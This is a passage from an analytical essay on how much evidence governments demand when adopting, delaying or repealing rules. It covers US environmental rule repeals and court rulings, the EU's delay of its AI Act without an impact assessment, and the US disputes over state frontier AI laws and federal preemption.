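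The figures come from agencies that wanted to adopt these rules, so they may be too favourable. This matters most for the turbine rule, which would fail a cost-benefit test if its benefits were less than half the estimate. The power plant rule would still pass with an error ten times as large. When Schoonover and Viscusi left out climate benefits, all but one of the rules still had benefits greater than their costs.

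### The case for making repeal easier

Rules accumulate, and Sunstein, though critical of the 2017 order, thinks agencies should streamline or drop many existing requirements. The law rarely requires agencies to reassess old rules, and courts seldom review a failure to do so. An agency's staff may also be attached to rules they spent years writing. Sunstein therefore sees some practical sense in a crude cap, which a president could use to force action from officials who would otherwise do nothing, although he thinks requiring regular reviews would work better.

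In an article for the Cato Institute, Viscusi and a co-author recall that the Reagan administration considered relaxing a limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Viscusi assessed the benefits, and comparing them with the costs clearly favoured a looser limit. But the more advanced companies had already paid to comply and didn't want their competitors spared the expense, so the administration dropped the idea.

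This is good evidence that bad rules can last, but it also complicates the case for repeal, because repeal can't return the money companies have already spent on the equipment. If $70 million of a rule's $100 million cost went to machines already installed, repeal saves only the remaining $30 million, while the public may lose all of the future benefits. An agency that counts the full original cost as savings will overstate the value of repeal.

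Supporters of White House review have also argued that agencies naturally regulate too much. Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who both ran OIRA under Reagan, wrote in 1986 that an agency will always want to spend too much on its own goals. Bagley and Revesz reply that the theories behind this claim could just as easily predict too little regulation. A few companies that each stand to lose millions can organise against a rule more easily than the millions of people who would each gain a little from it. If Bagley and Revesz are right, a review designed only to prevent excessive regulation will make some agencies' mistakes worse.

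OIRA's best argument is that every rule rests on a forecast, which experience can prove wrong. This is a reason to repeal some rules, and *State Farm* allows repeal on that ground. But once a rule has been in force for some years, the agency can find out what companies spent and whether the harm declined, which it could only predict beforehand. So it is reasonable to expect better evidence for a repeal than there was for the rule, at least where somebody kept records. Viscusi and his co-author propose that the government routinely publish such data, so that outside researchers could check decisions to adopt rules and decisions to repeal them.

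### How courts have treated fast repeals

Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, mainly as a procedure for emergencies. Even so, Hart-Curran and Kranz cite an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that found about 31 percent of final rules from late January to July 2025 skipped notice and comment. Agencies often did this in earlier years too. The Government Accountability Office found that they published about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without a prior proposal. Which rules agencies treat this way, and whether a court can act in time, matter more than the overall share.

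Courts often can't provide a remedy when an agency delays a rule without first taking public comments. In July 2025 the EPA issued an interim rule postponing emission deadlines for steel mills without taking comments first, and environmental groups sued within the month. In December, after taking comments, the agency replaced the interim rule with a final one. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026. It reasoned that even if the EPA had lacked good cause to skip comments, the final rule meant the court could no longer grant meaningful relief. As a result, no court examined the justification for the five months of delay under the interim rule.

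A challenge to the EPA's first delay of methane limits for oil and gas companies ended the same way. The final version of the delay is still before the D.C. Circuit, where the judges sounded doubtful at an October 2026 hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

The government's reasons for delaying the deadlines for coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, were even less consistent. In July 2025 the EPA called the deadlines infeasible. In October it decided that companies faced no significant immediate difficulty and withdrew the delay. In November President Trump exempted every coke plant for two years, saying the required technology was unproven. The government has argued that courts essentially can't review this exemption, which stayed in effect during the lawsuit.

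Judges have been stricter when an agency offered no reasoning of its own. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a halt to wind energy permits, because the agencies' only explanation was that the president had ordered it.

The clearest defeat for a fast repeal concerned the soot limit. The EPA first said it would write a new rule, which would have meant answering the health evidence. In November 2025 it instead asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the limit. The agency now agreed with industry that its previous leaders had lacked the authority to set the limit and had wrongly ignored costs. In June 2026, three judges unanimously rejected these arguments and upheld the limit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Douglas Ginsburg, who had defended White House review forty years earlier, wrote the opinion.

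*D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) presents the ruling as a refusal to let the government change a rule without proper procedure. The ruling had that effect, but the judges ruled against the EPA because its legal arguments were wrong, so an agency with better arguments might still change a rule this way. The EPA can also try to repeal the limit through an ordinary rulemaking. It would then have to address the views of its scientific advisers, who were divided over the old limit in 2020 but later agreed unanimously that the old limit was too high.

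Another ruling from the same court, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), gives OIRA's memo some support. The judges excused an agency from explaining its change of position because they agreed that the law left the agency no choice. The Harvard programme thinks the ruling may not help an agency that has any discretion.

The duty to consult the public has also stopped new safeguards. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out a Biden-era transport rule because of a procedural flaw involving a study used in its cost-benefit analysis. In August the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against energy standards for gas stoves and other cookers, which the Biden administration had issued without advance notice or comment. Anyone who objects to the EPA's unannounced delays should also accept the August ruling, even if the standards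 might have been useful.

In the most important of these cases, Massachusetts, California and other states sued in March 2026 over the repeal of the greenhouse gas finding. The case was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

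## The European Union's delay of its AI Act without an impact assessment

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and adopt them. Under the Commission's own "Better Regulation" rules, a proposal likely to have significant effects, whether it adds duties or removes them, should come with an impact assessment, a formal study of the expected costs and benefits. The Commission made one before it proposed the AI Act in 2021, but not before it proposed in November 2025 to delay and trim the Act.

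The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most of them concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems help decide who gets a job or a loan, and others are safety components of products such as medical devices. Their makers must test and document them, keep records and make sure a person can oversee them. The first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

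### The evidence for adopting the Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021) compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk systems, the same rules plus voluntary codes for other systems, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission chose the fourth. It had spent two years gathering evidence, with advice from 52 experts, and a public consultation in 2020 drew more than 1,200 responses. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first draft of the assessment and approved a revised one.

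The Commission estimated that compliance would cost at most about €10,000 for a company that already followed standard business procedures. Some companies would pay a further €3,000 to €7,500 to have a system checked. For the whole EU, it expected compliance to cost €100 million to €500 million a year and checks to cost about €100 million.

The Commission described the benefits mostly in words: safer products, less discrimination, better protection of rights, and wider use of AI because people would trust it. It estimated *C*, the cost of the safeguard in the break-even formula, and left the other terms to judgement.

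The cost estimate also assumed that technical standards would be ready in time. The law then changed after the Commission had assessed it. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added duties for general-purpose AI models and an "AI literacy" duty, which requires companies that make or use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. The impact assessment didn't cover the literacy duty, so this safeguard entered the Act with no official estimate of its cost.

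### The evidence for changing it

The proposal of November 2025 was called the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". The Better Regulation rules also call for an assessment when the Commission has a choice between policy options. The Commission had such a choice here, since it could have postponed the high-risk rules without changing anything else. Two months before the proposal, Parliament had asked for an impact assessment with every legislative proposal.

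The Commission relied instead on a four-week call for evidence, from 16 September to 14 October 2025, along with meetings, earlier consultations and two surveys. It set out the results in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Most businesses wanted more time. Consumer groups and other non-profits said a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

The staff document estimated that companies would save up to €429.5 million a year, nearly all of it from two changes. A third change, which would save almost nothing, was to end a duty to register certain systems in a public EU database. Under the Act, a company can exempt a system used in a high-risk field if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but it must still register the system. The Commission wanted to remove that requirement.

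| | High-risk rules | AI literacy | Register of exempted systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission proposed | Start later, once standards are ready | Governments encourage training; companies have no duty | No registration |
| Estimated saving per year | €68 million to €204 million | Up to €222.75 million | Up to €148,500 |
| Estimated loss of protection | No figure | No figure | No figure |
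| What became law | Start later, on fixed dates | Companies must support training but need not guarantee a result | Registration with fewer details |

### Where the savings figures come from

The literacy saving makes up just over half of the headline total. The Commission calculated it by multiplying the number of EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI, about 222,750, by €1,000, its own guess at the average extra cost. In its survey, 36 percent of respondents had put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, but the Commission reasoned that large companies were overrepresented and that many companies would train their staff anyway. Both points are sensible, but neither is a reason to choose €1,000 over €200, which would reduce the saving to about €45 million.

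The estimate for the later dates is better supported, but still weakly. The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and 44 responded. One question asked how much more the high-risk rules would cost without standards. Of those who answered it, 20 percent expected an increase of more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent, and the rest gave no figure. The exact percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

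From these answers the Commission derived an average increase of 34 percent. It doesn't show the calculation, but one gets the same result by using 80 for the top group and the middle of the range for the other two:

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34.

The average counts everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57 percent, and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million instead of €68 million to €204 million. The Commission may therefore have understated the case for its own delay. It also listed the saving as recurring, although the saving lasts only until the standards are ready.

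The Commission gave no figure for the loss of protection. It accepted that later dates could delay the benefits for people's rights, weighed this against the risk that companies would find the rules unworkable or extremely costly, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". That reasoning covers only the dates and doesn't discuss what people might lose if companies stopped registering exempted systems or training their staff.

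The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as one-sided. Rights are hard to price, and the Commission had not priced them in 2021 either. But it could have estimated how many high-risk systems would reach the market during the delay, and how many job applicants or borrowers they would be used to assess. Those estimates would have been no more speculative than the €1,000 figure.

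### What Parliament and the Council agreed

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted it on 16 June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the rules for systems used in fields such as hiring and credit by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

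The Commission had wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or similar guidance were ready, and no later than these two dates. The fixed dates give companies more certainty, but they keep the delay in place even if the missing standards that justified it arrive early.

The two institutions reversed some of the Commission's cuts. Companies must still register the systems they exempt, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. They must also take steps to support AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level. Machinery moved from the Act's main regime to its own safety law, which the Commission must update with matching requirements by August 2028.

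The deal also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material, if a system is meant for this or lacks reasonable protections against it. These bans had no impact assessment either. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, calls the harms real and severe but objects to the hurried way legislators added the bans. The paper is consistent, since it also condemns the delay for lacking a proper assessment.

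EDRi also points to a drawback of the delay that lasts beyond 2027. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design changes significantly. A company that sells one unit before then can keep selling the same model without complying. The original Act had a similar exception, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. High-risk systems meant for public authorities are the main exception and must comply by August 2030.

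In December 2026, the high-risk rules are still a year away. The new bans took effect on 2 December. A four-month grace period ended the same day, so makers of generative AI systems that were already on the market must now mark their output as artificial. The omnibus did not postpone the duties that makers of general-purpose AI models have had since August 2025.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Six days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other laws. The inquiry covered proposals on companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights abuses, on migrant smuggling, and on farming, but not the AI omnibus. In all three cases the Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations, saying the matter was urgent.

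According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the Commission argued that these rules are not binding law and allow exceptions in urgent cases. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that exceptions are possible but found that the Commission had never defined urgency. It had justified urgency with reasons ranging from farmers' protests to its leadership's priorities, so almost anything could qualify. In the farming case, it published its supporting evidence seven months after the law passed. In the supply chain case, it gave its departments less than 24 hours to comment, over a weekend.

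Two of these proposals loosened existing duties, but the migration proposals would strengthen policing and the criminal law. The Commission's habit of skipping assessments therefore extends beyond deregulation.

In February 2026 the Commission agreed to record and publish its reasons for each exception, to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal, and to consider clearer criteria for urgency. In April it listed some criteria, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the inquiry on 23 June, calls that criterion too vague. Anjinho welcomed the promises but was not convinced they would solve the problem, and said she would watch how the Commission applied them.

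The finding doesn't automatically apply to the AI omnibus, because the Commission called those changes technical rather than urgent, and its staff document has the same date as the proposal. One of Anjinho's criticisms applies more widely. She doubted that a call for evidence is enough, because people respond before they see what the Commission has decided to propose. The call for evidence on the AI omnibus closed five weeks before the proposal appeared.

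### What the late standards justify

The Commission's best defence is that the Act depended on work others had not finished. In 2023 it asked the European standards bodies to turn the high-risk requirements into technical standards, and they missed their deadline of August 2025. Many governments also missed a deadline that month to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and companies had caused neither delay.

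The standards are voluntary, so companies could comply without them. But a company that follows a standard is presumed to meet the law, and in some cases it can then assess its own system instead of paying an outside assessor. Small companies with few lawyers would have found it hardest to comply without a standard.

Whether the extra cost justified a delay depends on how much harm the rules would have prevented. If the high-risk rules normally cost companies €400 million a year, the middle of the 2021 estimate, they would cost 34 percent more, or €536 million a year, until the standards were ready. Starting on time would still have been worthwhile if the rules prevented more than €536 million of harm a year, but nobody had estimated whether they would. The lack of authorities strengthens the case for waiting, because rules that nobody is ready to enforce prevent less harm. Together, these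 reasons justify some delay, but they don't show that it had to be 16 months or that systems launched in the meantime should be permanently exempt.

None of this applies to the literacy duty, which needs no technical standard. The Commission objected separately that companies didn't know how much training was enough, and 54 percent of respondents to its survey reported extra costs for this reason. This is a good reason to explain the duty, or to limit it to companies whose AI could do real harm. But the Commission went further and concluded that the duty was not achieving its objective. The duty had applied for only nine months, and the staff document cites complaints and costs as evidence but includes no measure of what employees had learned.

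The case for ending registration was even weaker. The Commission estimated that registering takes two and a half hours and costs a company €100. It argued that the burden was unjustified because exempted systems pose no significant risk, but this assumes every company has classified its own system correctly. The White House made the same mistake when it let agencies skip public comment on rules the agencies had judged unlawful. Registration lets outsiders look for misclassified systems, and it requires information the company already has.

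By the Commission's figures, the register was worth keeping if it prevented more than €148,500 of harm a year across the EU. Parliament and the Council were right to keep it. They had less reason to drop the summary of a company's reasons, since doing so can save only a fraction of that €148,500 and removes the entry an outsider would most need to challenge an exemption.

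## Evidence offered in the American fights over frontier AI laws

American legislators can vote on a bill without an impact assessment like the one the European Commission is supposed to publish. When states began writing laws for frontier AI in 2024, most of the public evidence for and against them came from open letters, testimony and one governor's veto message.

The first major bill was California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500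 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

### The objection that evidence was thin

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. She wanted legislators to address harms that people could already observe, such as deepfakes and discrimination. She also pointed out that nobody had yet developed standard tests for the dangers the bill addressed.

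Lofgren's only source for the first claim was a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They found too little research to say how much risk these models add beyond that of existing tools. That finding supports the statement that the evidence was thin, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited Lofgren's letter when it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

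Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California also asked for a veto. Wiener replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the idea of waiting for perfect information "does not hold water". This answer was too easy, because the House members had asked for better tests and standards, not perfect information. It was fair to ask how a developer could judge whether a risk was unreasonable before anyone had agreed how to measure it.

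### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Marginal risk is the right thing to estimate. If a terrorist could learn just as much from a textbook, a rule about AI would prevent nothing, and *B* in the break-even formula would be zero. The best evidence at the time also favoured Casado. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported that when teams planned a mock biological attack with a chatbot's help, their plans were not significantly more workable than those of teams with only the internet. However, RAND tested 2023 models, and SB 1047 was mainly about later ones.

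Opponents of a similar bill in New York used a version of this argument. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the real danger is access to the materials for a weapon, not AI. But an attacker needs both knowledge and materials. Suppose 1,000 people want to build a weapon, 2 percent of them know how, and 5 percent of those can get the materials. One person succeeds. If AI raises the share with the knowledge from 2 to 10 percent, five people succeed, even though the materials are no easier to get.

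Casado's rule also favors opponents of regulation while the marginal risk is unknown. SB 1047 would have required developers to supply the evidence, which they can do by testing a model before its release. Under Casado's rule, legislators could not impose that duty until somebody had produced the evidence, much as the EPA once needed some data on a chemical before it could order tests.

### Forecasts of ruin and catastrophe

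Opponents asked for much less evidence for their own predictions about the bill. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) stated that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill's restrictions on open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI, according to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024). A coalition predicted, in a letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024), that liability would stop developers from making their large models open.

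Lofgren made the same prediction about open models, and added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. But thousands of companies had already accepted that risk by using models through OpenAI's servers, since OpenAI could cut off their access.

Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe as evidence that companies might avoid California. The case was real but a poor match, because Meta's main difficulty in Europe was with privacy rules on training data, while SB 1047 was about safety.

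The forecast about open models was more reasonable, because a company that may have to answer in court for what strangers do with its model has a reason to keep the model closed. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports Wiener's usual reply, that the cost thresholds exempted most startups. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an exempt startup could still lose access to a free model that a larger company decided not to release. Still, the strongest warnings overstated developers' liability, since the final bill required them to take reasonable care and did not make them pay for every misuse.

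Supporters of the bill also relied on forecasts. The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* warned of severe risks from the next generation of AI and called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Scott Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause the harms in question and that large models could make it easier. After the veto, his office called it "patently absurd" to imply that a bill written with leading AI researchers had no empirical basis.

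Expert judgement is some evidence that the hazard is real, but much weaker evidence that this bill would have reduced it. If compliance had cost the industry $25 million a year, the bill would have had to cut the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by 5 percentage points to justify that cost. For a $50 billion disaster, a cut of 0.05 points would have been enough. Supporters needed to argue that the bill could reduce the risk by roughly this much, and opponents who expected ruin needed to argue that compliance would cost far more.

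### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, writing that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, so he was not asking for proof from past disasters. But he did not say what evidence would have been enough.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He offered no evidence for this, and it is a better argument for a wider law than for no law. The blogger thezvi points out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom also insisted that developers must adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's main requirement.

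Newsom then commissioned, in his words, an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024), and chose three academics, including Li, to lead it. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It counted simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from other industries as evidence, along with observed harms. It also found that AI companies disclosed too little, and recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protection and assessment by outsiders. SB 1047 had included all three, so for the first year after the veto California lacked several of the measures that would have produced the evidence Newsom wanted.

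### Removing and blocking safeguards from Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also cancelled dozens of others. Three days later he issued another order, directing officials to identify anything done under Biden's order that might hinder innovation. Neither of Trump's orders included an estimate of what the reporting had cost companies or what the government had learned from it.

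Legally, the burden was even. The procedures that *State Farm* enforces apply to agencies, not to presidents, and Biden had also acted without taking public comments. But the government soon wanted this kind of information again. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift among administration officials after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. In early June, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

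In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. PYMNTS's *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025) reported that California and New York were pursuing frontier laws anyway. The bill included no federal safeguards to replace the state ones. Its backers were in effect claiming that no state would need to respond to a new hazard from AI before 2035, a stronger claim about the future than anything in SB 1047.

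On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many senators were more worried about children, musicians and states' rights than about frontier AI, so the vote was not a judgment on frontier AI. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt at preemption in November, which also failed.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade a court. By late November 2026, no court had ruled on its theory.

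The order may have changed state laws without a ruling. Joseph Dunne, in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits it with narrowing laws in several states, including Colorado. In May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. The new law is weaker and based on notices. But Governor Jared Polis had been asking legislators to rework the 2024 law since the day he signed it, so it might well have changed anyway.

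### The patchwork argument

The main argument for all these federal measures was that companies could not cope with a "patchwork" of state laws. Trump's December order stated that regulation by individual states creates one "by definition". Fifty states can pass fifty different laws, but it takes evidence to show whether they have done so and what it costs.

Campaigners for preemption (displacing state law with federal law or action) usually answered by counting bills. Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, warned Congress about more than 1,000 pending bills (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). In March 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks spoke of 1,200 bills and of states going in fifty directions. That month the Free State Foundation (2026) counted 726 and the think tank FREOPP counted 1,561. The totals differ partly because some groups count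 every bill introduced and others count only those still pending. Most of the bills in each count will never become law.

In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) reviewed the AI laws that states had enacted. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,136 bills related to AI and passed 136, of which only 26 directly regulated AI companies, or about one for every 44 bills introduced. Hayden also examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025. Many dealt with matters such as university funding or the government's own use of AI, while 33, in 12 states, placed specific duties on companies that develop or use AI.

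These counts refute the claim that companies face a thousand laws, but they don't show that the cost is low. One broad law can cost more than twenty narrow ones, and companies also spend money tracking bills that never pass.

Thierer's better argument was that one or two large states can set the rules for the whole country because companies will follow the strictest ones. But a company that does this has only one set of rules to follow, so its complaint is then that California's rules are too strict. To judge that complaint, legislators need to know what those rules cost and what they prevent.

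The useful counterpart to Casado's marginal risk is marginal cost, or how much a second state's law adds to the expenses of a company that already follows the first. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year to comply with California's law, and adding New York's raises the total to $2.2 million. A single national rule as strict as California's would then save the developer $200,000 a year. Many participants in the preemption debate argue as though a national rule would save the full cost of state laws.

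*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute post, argues that experience with other technologies shows a patchwork of state laws to be costly and confusing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in 2022 that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. That figure assumed that all fifty states would pass such laws. Privacy laws also cover many ordinary businesses, while the main duties in frontier AI laws fall on a handful of very large developers. The comparison is more useful for laws like Colorado's, which affected many employers and lenders.

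Measuring the cost of frontier laws would require counting staff time, legal fees and any product delays separately for each state. Developers have been keeping such records at least since California's law took effect in January 2026, so they are the right people to supply them. Anyone who wants to displace the laws also needs to estimate how much protection would be lost, and the bill counts measure neither that nor the costs.

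Constitutional law already assigns the burden of proof in part of this dispute. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, that many state AI bills impose costs on the rest of the country that "far outweigh local benefits". Since 1970 the Supreme Court has generally upheld an even-handed state law unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A company asking a court to strike down a state AI law on this ground must therefore show more than that the costs somewhat exceed the benefits, while Congress can preempt the same law without having to prove anything.

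### The bipartisan draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use the models. In return, large developers would have had federal duties similar to those in the state frontier laws.

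Under the three-year limit, states could regulate again after three years unless supporters of preemption persuaded Congress to extend it. By then, companies and regulators would have had three years of experience with a single national rule. The earlier ten-year ban would not have provided that experience.

| | Effect on state AI laws | Federal safeguards in return | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
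| Ban in the 2025 budget bill | Most unenforceable for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | None in the order itself | In force, without a court ruling |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | No laws on developing models for three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Narrower bill introduced, not passed |

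Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms. Days earlier, his group had begun running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". The draft was narrower than that because it let states regulate the use of AI, although critics expected it to affect more than its wording covered. Advocates who accuse Sacks of exaggerating the number of state laws should describe a preemption bill as accurately as they expect him to count those laws.

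Trahan's office had named some of the laws at stake, including a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Critics could therefore have compared the loss of particular laws with the new federal protections. Bullock did weigh the two, and concluded that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

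On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective, and when the evidence is unclear, the result would depend on whether the state or the company has to persuade the court.

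The bill had not passed by early December, and it expires with the current Congress in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), but Trump can still veto whatever they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for lighter rules.

### Why three states could still pass laws

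California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws despite all this. By then the evidence of risk was stronger than in 2024, and legislators were asking much less of developers. The smaller demands probably mattered more in California and New York.

Newsom signed California's SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. It dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its yearly audit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* finds that much of the law requires what large companies already claimed to do.

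New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a similar trade. According to Lawfare, the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to put in place "appropriate" safeguards against disasters. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) reports that Hochul signed it on December 19 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Trump had issued his order against state AI laws eight days earlier. The amendments weakened the patchwork argument, because the more alike two laws are, the less the second adds to a company's costs.

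The evidence had changed somewhat by then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. A developer's own tests are better evidence than a professor's forecast. But if this evidence had been the main reason for the new laws, they would probably require at least as much as SB 1047 would have. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead attributes the shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over that bill.

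Requiring less of companies can be a good response to weak evidence, but only if it reduces the law's cost by a larger proportion than the loss the law prevents. If both fall by the same proportion, the law becomes easier to pass, but the case for it is no stronger. The case for SB 53 therefore depends on whether publishing safety plans makes companies behave better, and on how much regulators learn from the reports.

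The Illinois law fits the changed evidence better. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, three months after the Mythos announcement, and Dunne notes that it is the only one in the country to require independent third-party audits, a duty that California had dropped. But Illinois legislators were already considering yearly audits in June 2025, so Mythos may have helped the law to pass but did not inspire it. By November 2026, the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (2026) described once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns", citing models that had exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

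Some critics of regulation have accepted these laws. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His view doesn't show that anyone who opposed the earlier bills has changed their mind, since scholars at the same think tank can disagree. The three laws also don't test the 2024 forecasts about lost startups and open models, because legislators left out most of the liability those forecasts depended on.

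## The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen academics published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence of AI's risks should meet a high standard. They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good.

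The academics didn't define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. This matters for a bill like SB 1047, which combined a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk with a duty to report incidents. A legislator could accept the academics' rule and still not know whether it counted against the whole bill or only the ban.

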